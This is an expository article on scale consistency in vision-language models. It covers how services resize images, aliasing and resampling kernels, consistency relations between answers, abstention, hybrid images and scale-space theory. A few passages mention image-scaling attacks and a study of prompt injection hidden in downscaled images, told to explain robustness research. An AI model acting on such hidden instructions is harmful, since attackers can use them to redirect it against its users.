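# Scale consistency as a robustness requirement for vision-language models

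## How does a vision-language model receive an image?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to read receipts, describe photographs, search satellite pictures and operate computers from screenshots. Few models can take images of every size, so software usually computes a new pixel grid for the image, most often a smaller one, before the model answers. This step is called resampling. A model can give different answers about the same picture when only its pixel size changes, even though a photograph of a dog still shows a dog at half the width. Attackers have also made images that show one thing at full size and another after downscaling.

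Scale consistency means that a model's answers about resampled versions of one image satisfy a relation specified in advance. The relation could be equality, but it could also be weaker, because a small copy often contains less information than a large one. Choosing a sensible relation requires some knowledge of how the model receives an image.

### From upload to answer

A phone camera commonly produces a photograph 4000 pixels wide and 3000 high. *Can't Find Waldo* (Schild and de Melo, 2026) describes how a vision-language model receives such an image through a chain of stages, each working only with the output of the one before. Preprocessing first resizes the image. The model then cuts it into square patches, typically 14 or 16 pixels on a side. A vision encoder, usually a type of neural network called a Vision Transformer, turns the patches into vectors, and a projection layer converts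 those vectors into visual tokens, which have the same form that the language model uses for words. The language model processes the visual tokens in one sequence with the words of the question and generates the answer.

Many models also merge neighbouring patches, so one visual token represents several patches. Alibaba's Qwen-VL models compress each block of 2 × 2 patches into one token. According to Google's *Vision understanding*, the company's open model Gemma 4 averages blocks of 3 × 3, so a budget of 280 tokens allows up to 2,520 patches.

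Resizing happens before any part of the system processes the question, so the software discards detail whether or not the question depends on it. The language model cannot recover that detail unless the surrounding application crops a region from the original file and sends it as a new image.

### Fixed size, tiles and native resolution

Early vision-language models such as LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP-2 resampled every image to one fixed size. Gemma 3 still uses a fixed size, 896 × 896 pixels, with an optional pan-and-scan mode for larger images. Without that mode, it reduces the 12-megapixel photograph to about 7% of its original pixel count. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Res-Bench* that a low fixed size tends to distort the fine detail needed to read text.

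Tiling gets around the encoder's fixed input size by cutting a large image into tiles and encoding each one separately, usually along with a thumbnail of the whole image. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) describes how InternVL, an open model family, does this. The software picks a grid of at most twelve cells whose shape best matches the image, resizes the image to fill that grid, and cuts it into tiles of 448 × 448 pixels, each of which becomes 256 visual tokens. Four tiles by three is the only grid within the limit that exactly matches a 4:3 photograph, so the photograph becomes 1792 × 1344 pixels and 3,072 tokens, before any thumbnail. A 400 × 300 copy has the same shape, so the software enlarges it to fill the same twelve tiles.

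The thumbnail shows the whole scene, which no single tile covers. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) describes a small cybersecurity model that used tiles without a thumbnail. To count the rows of a table or read a string that crossed the boundary between two tiles, the model had to combine evidence from separate encoder passes. On one test, the share of invented answers rose from between 0.18 and 0.26 to 0.86. Tiling was not the only change in that run, so the missing thumbnail may explain only part of the rise.

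Native-resolution models, such as the Qwen-VL series and Kimi-VL, encode the whole image at roughly its own dimensions instead of resizing it to a fixed input size, so the number of tokens grows with the number of pixels. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* reports that when the pixel budget was raised from 224 to 2048 pixels, the tile count of InternVL, which uses tiling, stayed the same for 70.2% of questions, while the token counts of Qwen-VL models grew by a factor of 34 to 88. Every native-resolution model still has a token limit, and the software shrinks images that exceed it, as it would for any other model.

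In *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026) use the term "visual configuration" for the internal image size, tiling and token grid that a model selects for an input of given dimensions. The configuration can change abruptly when those dimensions change slightly. In one of their examples, changing the height by a single pixel takes a model from four tiles to two.

### What current services do to a photograph

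Companies that sell access to these models publish their resizing rules. For its Claude models, Anthropic limits both the length of an image's longer side and the number of visual tokens, each of which covers 28 × 28 pixels. Anthropic's *Vision* gives limits of 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens for Claude 4.7 and later models, and 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens for the rest. The software finds the largest size that satisfies both limits and keeps the image's proportions, then pads the right and bottom edges up to a multiple of 28. The token limit usually determines the final size. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 1075 × 1520 pixels. Both sides are under 1,568, but the page needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens, so an older model receives it at 924 × 1307, padded to 924 × 1316. Developers can choose to receive an error instead of a silent resize.

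OpenAI counts patches of 32 × 32 pixels. For GPT-6 Astra, the "high" setting shrinks an image to at most 2,500 patches. The default keeps the image at full size in nearly all cases and rejects it if it needs more than 30,000 patches. For older models such as GPT-4o, the "high" setting fits the image into a 2048-pixel square and reduces the shorter side to 768 pixels. OpenAI then counts the 512-pixel square tiles needed to cover the result. Google specifies the number of tokens but not the pixel dimensions. According to Google's *Media resolution*, Gemini 3 and 4 models use about 280, 560, 1,120 or 2,240 tokens per image, depending on the setting, with 1,120 as the default.

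In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) compared rules of this kind with the token counts that the services reported for test images. The rules matched the reported counts for every image that the services accepted. The table shows what happens to the 4000 × 3000 photograph. The image sizes come from their study, except for GPT-4o, where both figures follow from OpenAI's rule.

| Model and setting | Image after resizing | Patches or tokens |
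|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 2212 × 1659 | 4,740 tokens |
| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4000 × 3000 | 11,750 patches |
| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" | 1824 × 1368 | 2,451 patches |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | long side about 2,300 (estimate) | 1,064 tokens |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4000 × 3008 | 11,750 tokens |
| GPT-4o, "high" | 1024 × 768 | 4 tiles, 765 tokens |

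The same file can therefore end up at anywhere from under one megapixel to twelve, depending on the model and a setting that many users never change. The results vary more for larger files. Vohra and Xu give the example of a car 20 pixels wide in an 8000 × 6000 drone photograph. Claude receives the car at about 6 pixels wide, while OpenAI's default setting returns an error for the whole image.

Agreement on token counts is good evidence about image size, at least where a token covers a known number of pixels. For Gemini it does not determine the size, so the table gives only an estimate, inferred from the smallest printed code the model could read. Google's pages do not settle the matter. *Image understanding* describes a different scheme, with 258 tokens for each 768-pixel tile, and does not specify which models use it. The counts that Vohra and Xu recorded for Gemini 3.5 and 3.8 fit the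 token caps.

Token counts also don't show how the resize calculates pixel values. Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's guides specify sizes or token budgets, but not the resampling kernel, the set of weights used to combine source pixels into each new pixel. Two kernels can produce images of the same size with very different content.

### Sampling, aliasing and kernels

A digital image is a grid of evenly spaced brightness samples, and the spacing limits how fine a pattern the grid can represent. The finest stripes a row of pixels can represent alternate between light and dark at every pixel, completing one cycle every two pixels. This frequency, 1/2 cycle per pixel, is called the Nyquist limit. If software shrinks the row by a factor *s*, the limit falls to 1/(2*s*) cycles per original pixel.

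When the software samples stripes finer than the new limit, they appear as coarser stripes that were never in the scene, an effect called aliasing. This happens because two patterns whose frequencies differ by a multiple of 1/*s* have identical values at every *s*-th pixel, so they are indistinguishable after sampling. The shimmering bands on a striped shirt in a video are a familiar example.

The method used to shrink an image can drastically change the result. For example, suppose every fourth pixel in a row is white (255), the rest are black (0), and software shrinks the row to a quarter of its length. If it keeps only the white pixels, the new row is all white. If it keeps only the pixels immediately to their right, the new row is all black. If it averages each group of four, every new pixel is 63.75, a dark grey equal to the average of the original row.

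The reason is visible when the row is written as a sum of waves. Number the pixels *n* = 0, 1, 2, … from a white one:

*x*(*n*) = 63.75 × [1 + 2 cos(π*n*/2) + cos(π*n*)]

The constant term is the average brightness. The two cosines have frequencies of 1/4 and 1/2 cycle per pixel, both above the new limit of 1/8. At *n* = 0, 4, 8 and so on, each cosine equals 1, the bracket adds up to 4, and the result is 255, so all the fine detail has turned into false brightness. Averaging over four neighbouring pixels cancels both cosines and leaves the constant. Anti-aliasing means removing detail that is too fine for the new grid before sampling.

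Resizing software computes each new pixel as a weighted average of source pixels around the matching position in the old image. The kernel determines how far that average reaches and how the weights fall off with distance. Nearest-neighbour copies a single pixel. Bilinear weights fall off linearly. Bicubic and Lanczos weights follow curves that dip below zero, which keeps edges sharper but can leave faint halos beside them. Area resampling averages every source pixel that the new pixel covers.

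A kernel's reach matters more than its shape. A kernel designed for enlarging images covers a small, fixed number of source pixels. When the software shrinks an image, it has to stretch the kernel by the shrink factor, or the kernel will miss most of the source pixels. Here is the same row again, with each new pixel centred on a group of four that begins with the white one.

| Kernel | Source pixels spanned, unstretched | Result, unstretched | Result, stretched fourfold |
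|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 255 or 0, depending on the pixel picked | no stretched form |
| Bilinear | 2 | 0 | 63.75 |
| Bicubic | 4 | 0 after clipping | 63.75 |
| Lanczos (three lobes) | 6 | 0 after clipping | 63.6 |
| Area | all 4 under the new pixel | 63.75 | already covers the group |

Bilinear downscaling can turn the same input black or grey, depending on the library. Pillow, a Python image library, stretches its kernels when it shrinks an image, while OpenCV, another widely used library, does not stretch its bilinear and bicubic kernels. Without stretching, only a few of the pixels a person sees affect the small copy, and image-scaling attacks depend on this.

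### Four meanings of "scale"

Writers use "scale" for at least four quantities: the size of an object within the picture, the number of pixels, the amount of detail, and the number of visual tokens. These often change together, which makes them easy to confuse.

The car in the drone photograph takes up 0.25% of the picture's width. Shrinking the whole photograph keeps that share the same but reduces the pixel count and destroys detail. Cropping the photograph around the car increases the car's share of the frame and keeps whatever detail the camera recorded of it. The lens, the focus and every earlier resampling limit how much detail the image contains, and no later resize can raise that limit.

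Upsampling adds pixels but no detail, so Schild and de Melo use it as an experimental tool. They enlarge test images by bicubic interpolation, which keeps every object's share of the frame constant. In a native-resolution model, the same content then spreads over more tokens, with less information in each. Gemini instead turns a 4:3 image into the same 38 × 28 grid of tokens at a given setting, however large the file is. A Gemini token can therefore carry very different amounts of detail. Vohra and Xu found that Gemini 3.8 Flash could read letters 0.15 of a token tall on a canvas 1024 pixels wide, and letters only 0.06 of a token tall on one 8000 pixels wide.

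The second tool in the same study is padding, in which the experimenters place the original image on a larger white canvas. This adds tokens without changing the picture's own pixels, but only if the canvas stays within the model's limits. A current Claude model accepts a 1000 × 1000 image at full size. If that image is placed on a 4000 × 4000 canvas, the service follows Anthropic's rule and shrinks the whole canvas to 1932 × 1932, which leaves the picture about 480 pixels wide.

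## What should stay the same when an image is resampled?

How much an answer may change between resampled copies of an image depends on the question. Suppose a 1024 × 2048 pixel photograph shows a till receipt with a printed total of £48.60, in digits 32 pixels tall, and the question is "What is the total?" In copies of 512 × 1024, 256 × 512 and 64 × 128 pixels, the digits are 16, 8 and 2 pixels tall.

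Vohra and Xu measured how small text can get before current models stop reading it. On an image 1024 pixels wide, their seven models could read a random five-character code half the time when its capitals were about 4 to 6 pixels tall. No model read any code correctly when the letters reached it at less than half the size it needed. A good model should therefore be able to read the three larger copies of the receipt but not the smallest.

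### Four ways to compare two answers

Let *A*(*x*, *q*) be the answer that model *A* gives to question *q* about image *x*, and let *R*(*x*) be a resampled copy of that image. The simplest requirement is exact equality:

*A*(*R*(*x*), *q*) = *A*(*x*, *q*)

Software has to put answers into a standard form before comparing them, because "£48.60" and "48.60 pounds" should count as the same answer. Answers can also vary when the image doesn't change. When Vohra and Xu sent a tenth of their test images a second time, between 84% and 100% of the repeat readings gave the same code. *A* therefore has to mean the answer with random sampling switched off, or the most common answer over several runs, and a practical test needs statistical thresholds.

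For numerical answers, equality within a tolerance may be enough:

|*A*(*R*(*x*), *q*) − *A*(*x*, *q*)| ≤ *ε* |*A*(*x*, *q*)|

The tolerance *ε* has to suit the task. When Lin and colleagues graded answers against the correct ones, they allowed a 5% error for charts but required an exact match for documents, apart from differences in formatting. A 5% tolerance would accept a wrong total for the receipt, because a model that mistakes the 8 for a 6 answers £46.60, which is only 4.1% too low. Each answer also has to be compared with the answer for one fixed copy, such as the original. If each answer only has to be within 5% of the answer for the next larger copy, the differences can build up, and the answer could more than double after fifteen steps.

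Answers that state positions or pixel sizes should change when the image does, in a way that matches the resize. This is covariance. If *R* multiplies the width and height by *s*, then

*A*(*R*(*x*), *q*) = *s* · *A*(*x*, *q*)

If the total on the receipt starts 720 pixels from the left edge of the original, it starts 180 pixels from the left edge of the quarter-size copy. A model that answered 720 both times would pass a test for equal answers, but its second answer would point outside the smaller picture. Expressing the position as a fraction of the width avoids this problem, because the total starts 70.3% of the way across in both copies. Vohra and Xu asked models to locate regions this way. Pixel answers also need a tolerance for rounding, because half a pixel in the quarter-size copy corresponds to two pixels in the original.

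Some answers should change in neither of these ways. "Is the text sharp enough to read?" has different correct answers for the largest and smallest receipts, and for "What is the total?" the best answer to the smallest copy is "cannot tell". Monotone refinement allows for this loss. Treat an answer as a set of claims, and write *a* ⊑ *b* when answer *b* supports every claim in answer *a*. Then "a dog" ⊑ "a brown dachshund", and "between £40 and £50" ⊑ "£48.60". "Cannot tell", written ⊥, makes no claim about the content, so ⊥ ⊑ *b* for every *b*. When *R* shrinks the image, the requirement is

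*A*(*R*(*x*), *q*) ⊑ *A*(*x*, *q*)

Under monotone refinement, a model may make fewer claims about a smaller copy of an image than about the original, but its answer to the original must support every claim it makes about the copy. Scale-space theory has a related rule for images, the causality axiom, under which smoothing must not create new structure. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, studied a kind of attack that violates monotone refinement. They counted an attack as successful when a model found a hidden instruction in the small version of an image but not in the large one.

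Enlarging an image by interpolation, unlike shrinking it, removes no detail, so it is reasonable to require the same output for the enlarged copy as for the original, provided the copy stays within the model's size limit.

### Why equality cannot hold at every size

Suppose a model must keep its answer whenever resampling makes an image one pixel narrower or one pixel shorter. For any single resize this seems reasonable, since nobody would expect a photograph 3,999 pixels wide to mean something different from one 4,000 pixels wide. But the steps form a chain. After 3,999 + 2,999 = 6,998 of them, a 4000 × 3000 photograph has become a single pixel *p*, and the answer has to survive every step:

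*A*(*x*, *q*) = *A*(*R*₁(*x*), *q*) = *A*(*R*₂(*R*₁(*x*)), *q*) = … = *A*(*p*, *q*)

If a model's answer must stay the same at every step as an image is shrunk to a single pixel, then all images that end at the same pixel must get the same answer. A photograph with a dog on the left and its mirror image end at the same pixel if both are shrunk with a kernel that treats left and right alike, because the two stay mirror images at every step and a single pixel is its own mirror image. The model must therefore give both photographs the same answer to "Is the dog on the left?", so it gets at least one wrong.

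*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) makes a similar point about small changes to pixel values. A classifier cannot keep its answer constant around every possible image "unless the model is entirely degenerate", because some images always lie next to a boundary between two answers.

One solution is to stop the chain at a minimum size, *n*(*q*), that depends on the question. Images that look identical at that size must still share an answer, which is harmless as long as the copy has enough detail to answer the question. A sensible limit for the receipt total is 256 × 512 pixels, though it could be much lower for "Is this a receipt?"

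How to find *n*(*q*) in general is less clear. Using the smallest text a model can read would give weaker models an easier requirement and set the limit too low for many questions about objects. In V\*Bench, a set of questions about small objects in large photographs, the median target's shorter side is 36 pixels, well above the reading limit. Vohra and Xu still raised the accuracy of Claude and Gemini models on it by 8 to 18 percentage points by sending the photographs as tiles.

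Human performance offers a standard that does not depend on the model. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) showed images to about 2,000 people for a fifth of a second each and asked whether they contained a car. They measured how much blur, frost, compression or other distortion people could tolerate before their performance dropped significantly, and required vision systems to stay reliable over the same range. None of their eight distortions was a resize, so size limits would need a new experiment. Limits measured at a fifth of a second would also be a poor standard for receipts, which people can hold close and read for as long as they like.

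### Abstention and the accuracy floor

The other way to break the chain is to let the model abstain. Leino and colleagues add the answer ⊥ and treat two answers as compatible if they are the same or either is ⊥. Any two images within a set distance of each other must get compatible answers. Compatibility doesn't carry along a chain, because "left" and "right" are each compatible with ⊥ but not with each other. A model can therefore abstain on the images in between and still give different answers at the two ends. This is one of several competing definitions of "global robustness". *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) found no agreement on the term.

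If monotone refinement holds at each step in a chain of resized images, it holds across the whole chain, but it doesn't force all the images to share an answer. In the dog example, both "left" and "right" must support the answer for the single pixel, so that answer can only be "cannot tell". More generally, a model's answer for a small copy must be supported by its answers for all the larger images that could have produced that copy. For instance, if the 64 × 128 receipt still shows how many digits the total has, the model could answer "between £10 and £99.99".

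A model that always answers "cannot tell" satisfies both rules, which is a weakness they share. Leino and colleagues note this problem and score by the share of test images that the classifiers label both correctly and with a proof of robustness. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) also warns that a classifier that abstains too readily will answer "don't know" even to ordinary images.

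A consistency requirement therefore needs an accuracy floor. At every size from *n*(*q*) upwards, the model must answer at least a stated share of test questions correctly, and "cannot tell" counts as a failure. Below *n*(*q*), the floor does not apply and the model may abstain freely. The floor makes robustness harder to achieve, because a classifier becomes robust near a boundary between answers by abstaining there. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that, in a two-class problem, any classifier with an abstain option trades ordinary performance against robustness.

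Current models abstain, but not reliably. Vohra and Xu looked at questions that a model answered correctly from tiles but not from the whole photograph, most likely because the detail was too small there. The two Claude and two Gemini models chose "cannot tell" in 49% to 57% of these cases, which monotone refinement permits. The remaining answers violated it by contradicting what the same model had found in the tiles. The Claude models gave most of those answers with low stated confidence, so only 5% to 9% of all the cases were confident errors, compared with 43% to 48% for the Gemini models.

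Question format also seems to matter. On printed codes far too small to read, all seven models rarely claimed to have read anything. Vohra and Xu suggest that multiple-choice questions encourage guessing because they always offer a plausible option. If so, a test using only one format could badly misjudge how a model behaves with the other.

### Consistent and wrong

None of the four relations mentions the correct answer, so a model can satisfy them while being wrong at every size. That has a practical advantage, because engineers can check consistency on images that nobody has labelled. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, do this with the entropy of a model's answers to altered versions of one image:

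*H* = −Σ *p*ₐ log *p*ₐ

Here *p*ₐ is the share of versions that receive answer *a*. The entropy is zero only when all the answers agree. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that models were much more likely to be right on questions with zero entropy, so stability is useful evidence of correctness, but it does not guarantee it. Schild and de Melo found that Llama-3.2-11B, an open model from Meta, was wrong on 11.4% of test questions under every resizing and padding condition they tried.

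Making a model more consistent can make it less accurate. Lin and colleagues forced pairs of nearly identical images into the same visual configuration. For the open model MiniCPM-V-4.5, this meant using the smaller number of tiles for both images. Disagreement between the model's answers for the two images fell by 4.8 percentage points, but accuracy also fell by 2.7 points.

Hu and colleagues define a separate requirement for each goal. "Prediction-preservation" compares a model's outputs before and after a distortion, without using labels. "Correctness-preservation" uses labels and requires accuracy on distorted images to be at least as high as on the originals. Because this requirement is relative, it does not set a minimum accuracy, which would take an absolute number. In a small worked example, an image classifier correctly labels one of three original photographs and two of six brightened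 or darkened copies. It passes because both accuracies are 33%.

The table applies these ideas to six invented models that read the receipt. "Readable sizes" means the three larger copies.

| Model's behaviour | 32 px digits | 16 px | 8 px | 2 px | Equal at readable sizes | Monotone refinement, all sizes | Correct at readable sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | £48.60 | £48.60 | £48.60 | cannot tell | yes | yes | yes |
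| Misreads small digits | £48.60 | £48.60 | £46.60 | cannot tell | no | no | no |
| Always misreads | £46.60 | £46.60 | £46.60 | cannot tell | yes | yes | no |
| Never answers | cannot tell | cannot tell | cannot tell | cannot tell | yes | yes | no |
| Guesses at unreadable text | £48.60 | £48.60 | £48.60 | £71.20 | yes | no | yes |
| Reads only reduced copies | cannot tell | £48.60 | £48.60 | cannot tell | no | no | no |

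If equality had to hold at all four sizes, only the model that never answers would pass. A 5% tolerance at the readable sizes would pass the model that misreads small digits. The compatibility rule of Leino and colleagues would accept the model that reads only reduced copies, because the rule ignores which of the two images the model abstained on. Entropy cannot distinguish the careful model from the one that guesses, because each gives one answer three times and another once, for an entropy of 0.56 (using natural logarithms). Only the careful model satisfies both monotone refinement and the accuracy condition. Location is a separate question, for which the careful model should report the left edge of the total at 720, 360 and 180 pixels in the readable copies.

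### When people see different things too

So far the small copy has contained less than the large one. Hybrid images are harder, because the small copy appears to show something else. Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006), in *Hybrid images*, made them by adding the coarse structure of one picture to the fine detail of another:

*H* = *I*₁ · *G*₁ + *I*₂ · (1 − *G*₂)

The multiplication applies to the pictures' spatial frequencies. *G*₁ keeps the low frequencies of picture *I*₁, and 1 − *G*₂ keeps the high frequencies of picture *I*₂. One of the resulting hybrids looks like a tiger from nearby and a cheetah from a few metres away.

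Shrinking a hybrid image, which combines a coarse picture with a fine one, has much the same effect as stepping back from it. In one published example, the coarse picture fades out around 16 cycles per image and the fine picture fades in around 48. A copy 64 pixels wide can represent at most 32 cycles, so anti-aliased downscaling keeps most of the coarse picture and removes most of the fine one.

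People would fail an equality test on such images. They would also fail monotone refinement, because "a tiger" does not support "a cheetah". They can't easily correct themselves, since Oliva and colleagues report that consciously switching to the other picture is almost impossible without changing the viewing distance. Some hybrids don't cause this conflict. For example, the same paper describes text that people can read from less than a metre away but that blends into a text-like texture at two metres. Monotone refinement allows a person to read the text up close and answer "cannot tell" from afar.

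Human judgements also depend on what the viewer saw earlier. Brady and Oliva (2012), in *Spatial Frequency Integration During Active Perception*, asked people to walk towards or away from hybrid faces and stop when both faces seemed equally visible. People who approached stopped at about the distance that their judgements from fixed positions predicted. People who walked away kept seeing the fine-detail face for about another 107 centimetres. The result was nearly the same for a second group, who sat still while the image shrank on a monitor. So if human performance sets the standard for a small copy, the participants should not have seen the large one first, because a model that receives only the small copy has no memory of the large one.

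Image-recognition networks also switch between the pictures in a hybrid image. Borji (2022), in *CNNs and Transformers Perceive Hybrid Images Similar to Humans*, tested networks on 63,000 fruit hybrids and found that their predictions broadly matched human perception. But people have an advantage when they can choose how to look. Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SMSP*, hid letters, digits and Chinese characters in textures and realistic scenes. Ten participants, who could squint or step back, identified about 99% of them. Six vision-language models released in 2025 averaged between 1% and 29%, depending on the model and the type of background.

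Much of what the models missed could be recovered from the same files. When the researchers filtered out fine detail and shrank the images by several amounts, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 13% to 84%. Li, Cai and Wang (2025), in *SemVink*, found an even larger effect with eleven older models, which recognised almost no hidden words or objects at full size but 91% to 100% of them when the images were shrunk to between 32 and 128 pixels. Newer models may do better at full size. Whatever the model, software can compute the small copy from the large one but not the reverse, so the large file contains everything the small copy shows.

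Monotone refinement can therefore apply to hybrid images if the answer for the large copy has to cover both readings. For example, "a tiger up close, a cheetah from a distance" supports the answer "a cheetah" for the small copy. The model must then describe more than a person would see from one place, but no more than a person could see by stepping back.

If the model may instead describe only the fine picture at full size, the only safe answer to almost any small picture is "cannot tell", because someone can construct a larger image that shrinks to it but whose fine detail shows something else. A specification could avoid this by excluding images whose coarse and fine content conflict, which would matter little for ordinary photographs. But attackers make such images on purpose, so the exclusion would remove the cases where a security requirement matters most.

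## What do the scale-space axioms say?

Monotone refinement restricts how a model's answers may change as an image shrinks. Scale-space theory places a similar restriction on the image itself. It describes how an image changes as blur increases, and its central problem is to find a blur that removes structure without adding any. Gaussian blur, found in most photo editors, is the only solution that meets a short list of conditions called the scale-space axioms.

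Iijima derived the theory in Japan in 1959, about two decades before Western researchers rediscovered the idea (Shocher, 2026, *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*). According to Pauwels (1998), in *Linear and Non-Linear Scale-Spaces in Computer Vision*, the rediscovery came from Witkin's 1983 study of edges in one-dimensional signals, such as the brightness along a row of pixels. Both edges and noise produce inflection points, where the second derivative crosses zero. Witkin noticed that Gaussian blur never increased the number of these crossings, so those that survive heavy blurring probably mark real edges.

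In 1984 Koenderink turned this observation into a principle for images, called causality. It requires every grey level in a blurred picture to have a cause in the sharper one, so that "no spurious detail should be generated when the resolution is diminished". In 1986 Babaud and colleagues, and separately Yuille and Poggio, published proofs that the Gaussian is the only filter that meets conditions of this kind. Tony Lindeberg extended the theory to pixel grids in 1990 and published a more general version in 2011.

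### Blur as heat flow

Let *f*(*x*) be the brightness of an image at the point *x* = (*x*₁, *x*₂). A Gaussian blur replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it, and the weights follow a bell curve:

*g*(*x*; *t*) = (1/2π*t*) exp(−(*x*₁² + *x*₂²)/2*t*)

The parameter *t* is the variance of the curve. Its square root *σ*, the standard deviation, gives the width of the blur in pixels. The Gaussian scale space of the image is the whole family of blurred versions:

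*L*(*x*; *t*) = ∫ *g*(*u*; *t*) *f*(*x* − *u*) d*u*, with *L*(*x*; 0) = *f*(*x*)

This operation, a weighted average with the same weights at every point, is called convolution. The family also solves the diffusion equation:

∂*L*/∂*t* = ½ (∂²*L*/∂*x*₁² + ∂²*L*/∂*x*₂²)

Physicists use the same equation for heat spreading through a metal plate. If brightness stands for temperature, blurring a picture with variance *t* is the same as letting the heat spread for time *t*.

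A Gaussian blur acts separately on each wave in a picture, multiplying its contrast by exp(−*t*|*ω*|²/2), where |*ω*| is 2π divided by the wavelength. With *σ* = 5, stripes that repeat every 20 pixels keep 29% of their contrast, and those that repeat every 10 pixels keep only 0.7%.

None of this changes the number of pixels. When software makes a smaller copy, the blur can serve as the anti-aliasing step before sampling.

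### The axioms

Let *T*ₜ be an unknown operation that turns an image *f* into its version at scale *t*, so that *L*(·; *t*) = *T*ₜ*f*, without assuming that it is Gaussian smoothing. The table gives the conditions on *T*ₜ, with an unknown kernel *h* in place of *g*. Most of the formulas and reasons follow Lindeberg's *Invariance of visual operations at the level of receptive fields* (2012).

| Axiom | Formula | Purpose |
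|---|---|---|
| Linearity | *T*ₜ(*af*₁ + *bf*₂) = *aT*ₜ*f*₁ + *bT*ₜ*f*₂ | Avoids early decisions that later processing cannot undo |
| Shift invariance | *T*ₜ(*Df*) = *D*(*T*ₜ*f*), where *D* moves the picture by a fixed distance | Treats an object the same wherever it appears |
| Positivity | *h*(*u*; *t*) ≥ 0 | Keeps new values within the range of the old ones |
| Normalisation | ∫ *h*(*u*; *t*) d*u* = 1 | Keeps flat areas at the same brightness |
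| Semigroup | *T*ᵣ(*T*ₜ*f*) = *T*ᵣ₊ₜ*f*, and *T*₀*f* = *f* | Gives every step from fine to coarse the same form |
| Rotational symmetry | *h*(*u*; *t*) depends only on *t* and the length of *u* | Prefers no direction |
| Scale covariance | *L*′(*sx*; *s*²*t*) = *L*(*x*; *t*) whenever *f*′(*sx*) = *f*(*x*) | Prefers no size |
| Non-creation of extrema (one dimension) | *N*(*r*) ≤ *N*(*t*) for *r* > *t*, where *N* counts peaks and dips | Prevents new structure |
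| Non-enhancement of extrema (any dimension) | ∂*L*/∂*t* ≤ 0 at a local maximum, ≥ 0 at a local minimum | Lets no peak grow and no dip deepen |

Linearity and shift invariance together imply that *T*ₜ is a convolution with some kernel *h*, and the other axioms restrict that kernel. Positivity and normalisation make each new value a weighted average of the original values, with no negative weights. Bicubic and Lanczos kernels violate positivity because some of their weights are negative.

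The semigroup axiom requires two blurs in a row to equal one larger blur from the same family. For Gaussians, the variances add. Smoothing with standard deviation 3 and then 4 gives a variance of 9 + 16 = 25, the same as smoothing once with standard deviation 5. On the 20-pixel stripes, the first blur leaves 64% of the contrast and the second leaves 45% of what remains, for a total of 29%, the same as the single blur.

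Ordinary resizing often breaks this rule. Shocher shrank 50 image crops from 2,047 pixels to 255, either directly or in two to five steps. With standard software libraries, the number of steps changed the output and some of the labels an image classifier gave it.

Part of the problem is that software doesn't account for the blur already in the picture. Suppose a camera has blurred a scene with a Gaussian of standard deviation 0.5 pixels, and software then halves the picture's width and height. To match a photograph taken by the same camera from twice as far away, the smaller image needs a blur with a standard deviation of half a new pixel, which is one old pixel, or a variance of 1. The picture already has a variance of 0.25, so the software should add 0.75. The usual method stretches the same Gaussian by the shrink factor, which adds 1.

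Scale covariance means that a picture can be blurred and enlarged in either order with the same result, provided the blur is scaled with the picture. Blurring with standard deviation 3 and then doubling the picture's size gives the same result as doubling it first and blurring with standard deviation 6. The formula in the table uses *s*² because *t* is a variance. Other families of kernels can satisfy the axiom with a different power of *s*, as long as the kernels at all scales are stretched copies of one shape.

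Gaussian blur satisfies non-enhancement because it follows the diffusion equation. At a local maximum the brightness does not curve upwards in any direction, so both second derivatives are zero or negative, and ∂*L*/∂*t* cannot be positive. The same argument with the signs reversed applies to local minima.

### Why only the Gaussian?

The uniqueness argument is easiest to follow in terms of waves. Convolution multiplies the contrast of each wave by a factor *ĥ*(*ω*; *t*), and blurring twice multiplies it twice. The semigroup axiom therefore becomes

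*ĥ*(*ω*; *r*) · *ĥ*(*ω*; *t*) = *ĥ*(*ω*; *r* + *t*)

A continuous function that turns sums into products in this way must be an exponential, so *ĥ*(*ω*; *t*) = exp(−*t* *ψ*(*ω*)) for some function *ψ*. Under rotational symmetry, *ψ* can depend only on |*ω*|. Under scale covariance, making every wave *s* times finer must have the same effect as multiplying the amount of blur by some factor *k*(*s*), so *ψ*(*s*|*ω*|) = *k*(*s*) *ψ*(|*ω*|). Only powers behave like this, which leaves

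*ĥ*(*ω*; *t*) = exp(−*ct*|*ω*|^*α*)

The constant *c* only sets the units of *t*. The exponent *α* determines the shape of the kernel, and *α* = 2 gives the Gaussian.

In *An extended class of scale-invariant and recursive scale space filters*, Pauwels, Van Gool and colleagues (1995) assume only linear, isotropic convolution filters, the semigroup property (which they call recursivity) and scale invariance. These assumptions give a family of filters that includes the Gaussian and has one free parameter, *α*. Blur widths combine differently for the other members of the family. With *α* = 1, a blur of width 3 followed by a blur of width 4 has a total width of 7, whereas Gaussian blurs of the same widths give 5.

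Non-enhancement removes the alternatives. For *α* = 4 in one dimension, the diffusion equation becomes

∂*L*/∂*t* = −*c* ∂⁴*L*/∂*x*⁴

The signal *f*(*x*) = 1 − *x*² − *x*⁴ has a peak at *x* = 0. Its fourth derivative there is −24, so ∂*L*/∂*t* = 24*c*, and the blur makes the peak higher. For *α* = 1, with *c* = 1, the rate of change at *x* is

∂*L*/∂*t* = (1/π) ∫ [*L*(*x* + *u*; *t*) − *L*(*x*; *t*)] / *u*² d*u*

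Every point brighter than *x*, however far away, pushes the value at *x* upwards, so the moon can make a faint star in the same picture brighter. A very small Gaussian blur doesn't have this effect, because the diffusion equation depends only on each point's immediate surroundings.

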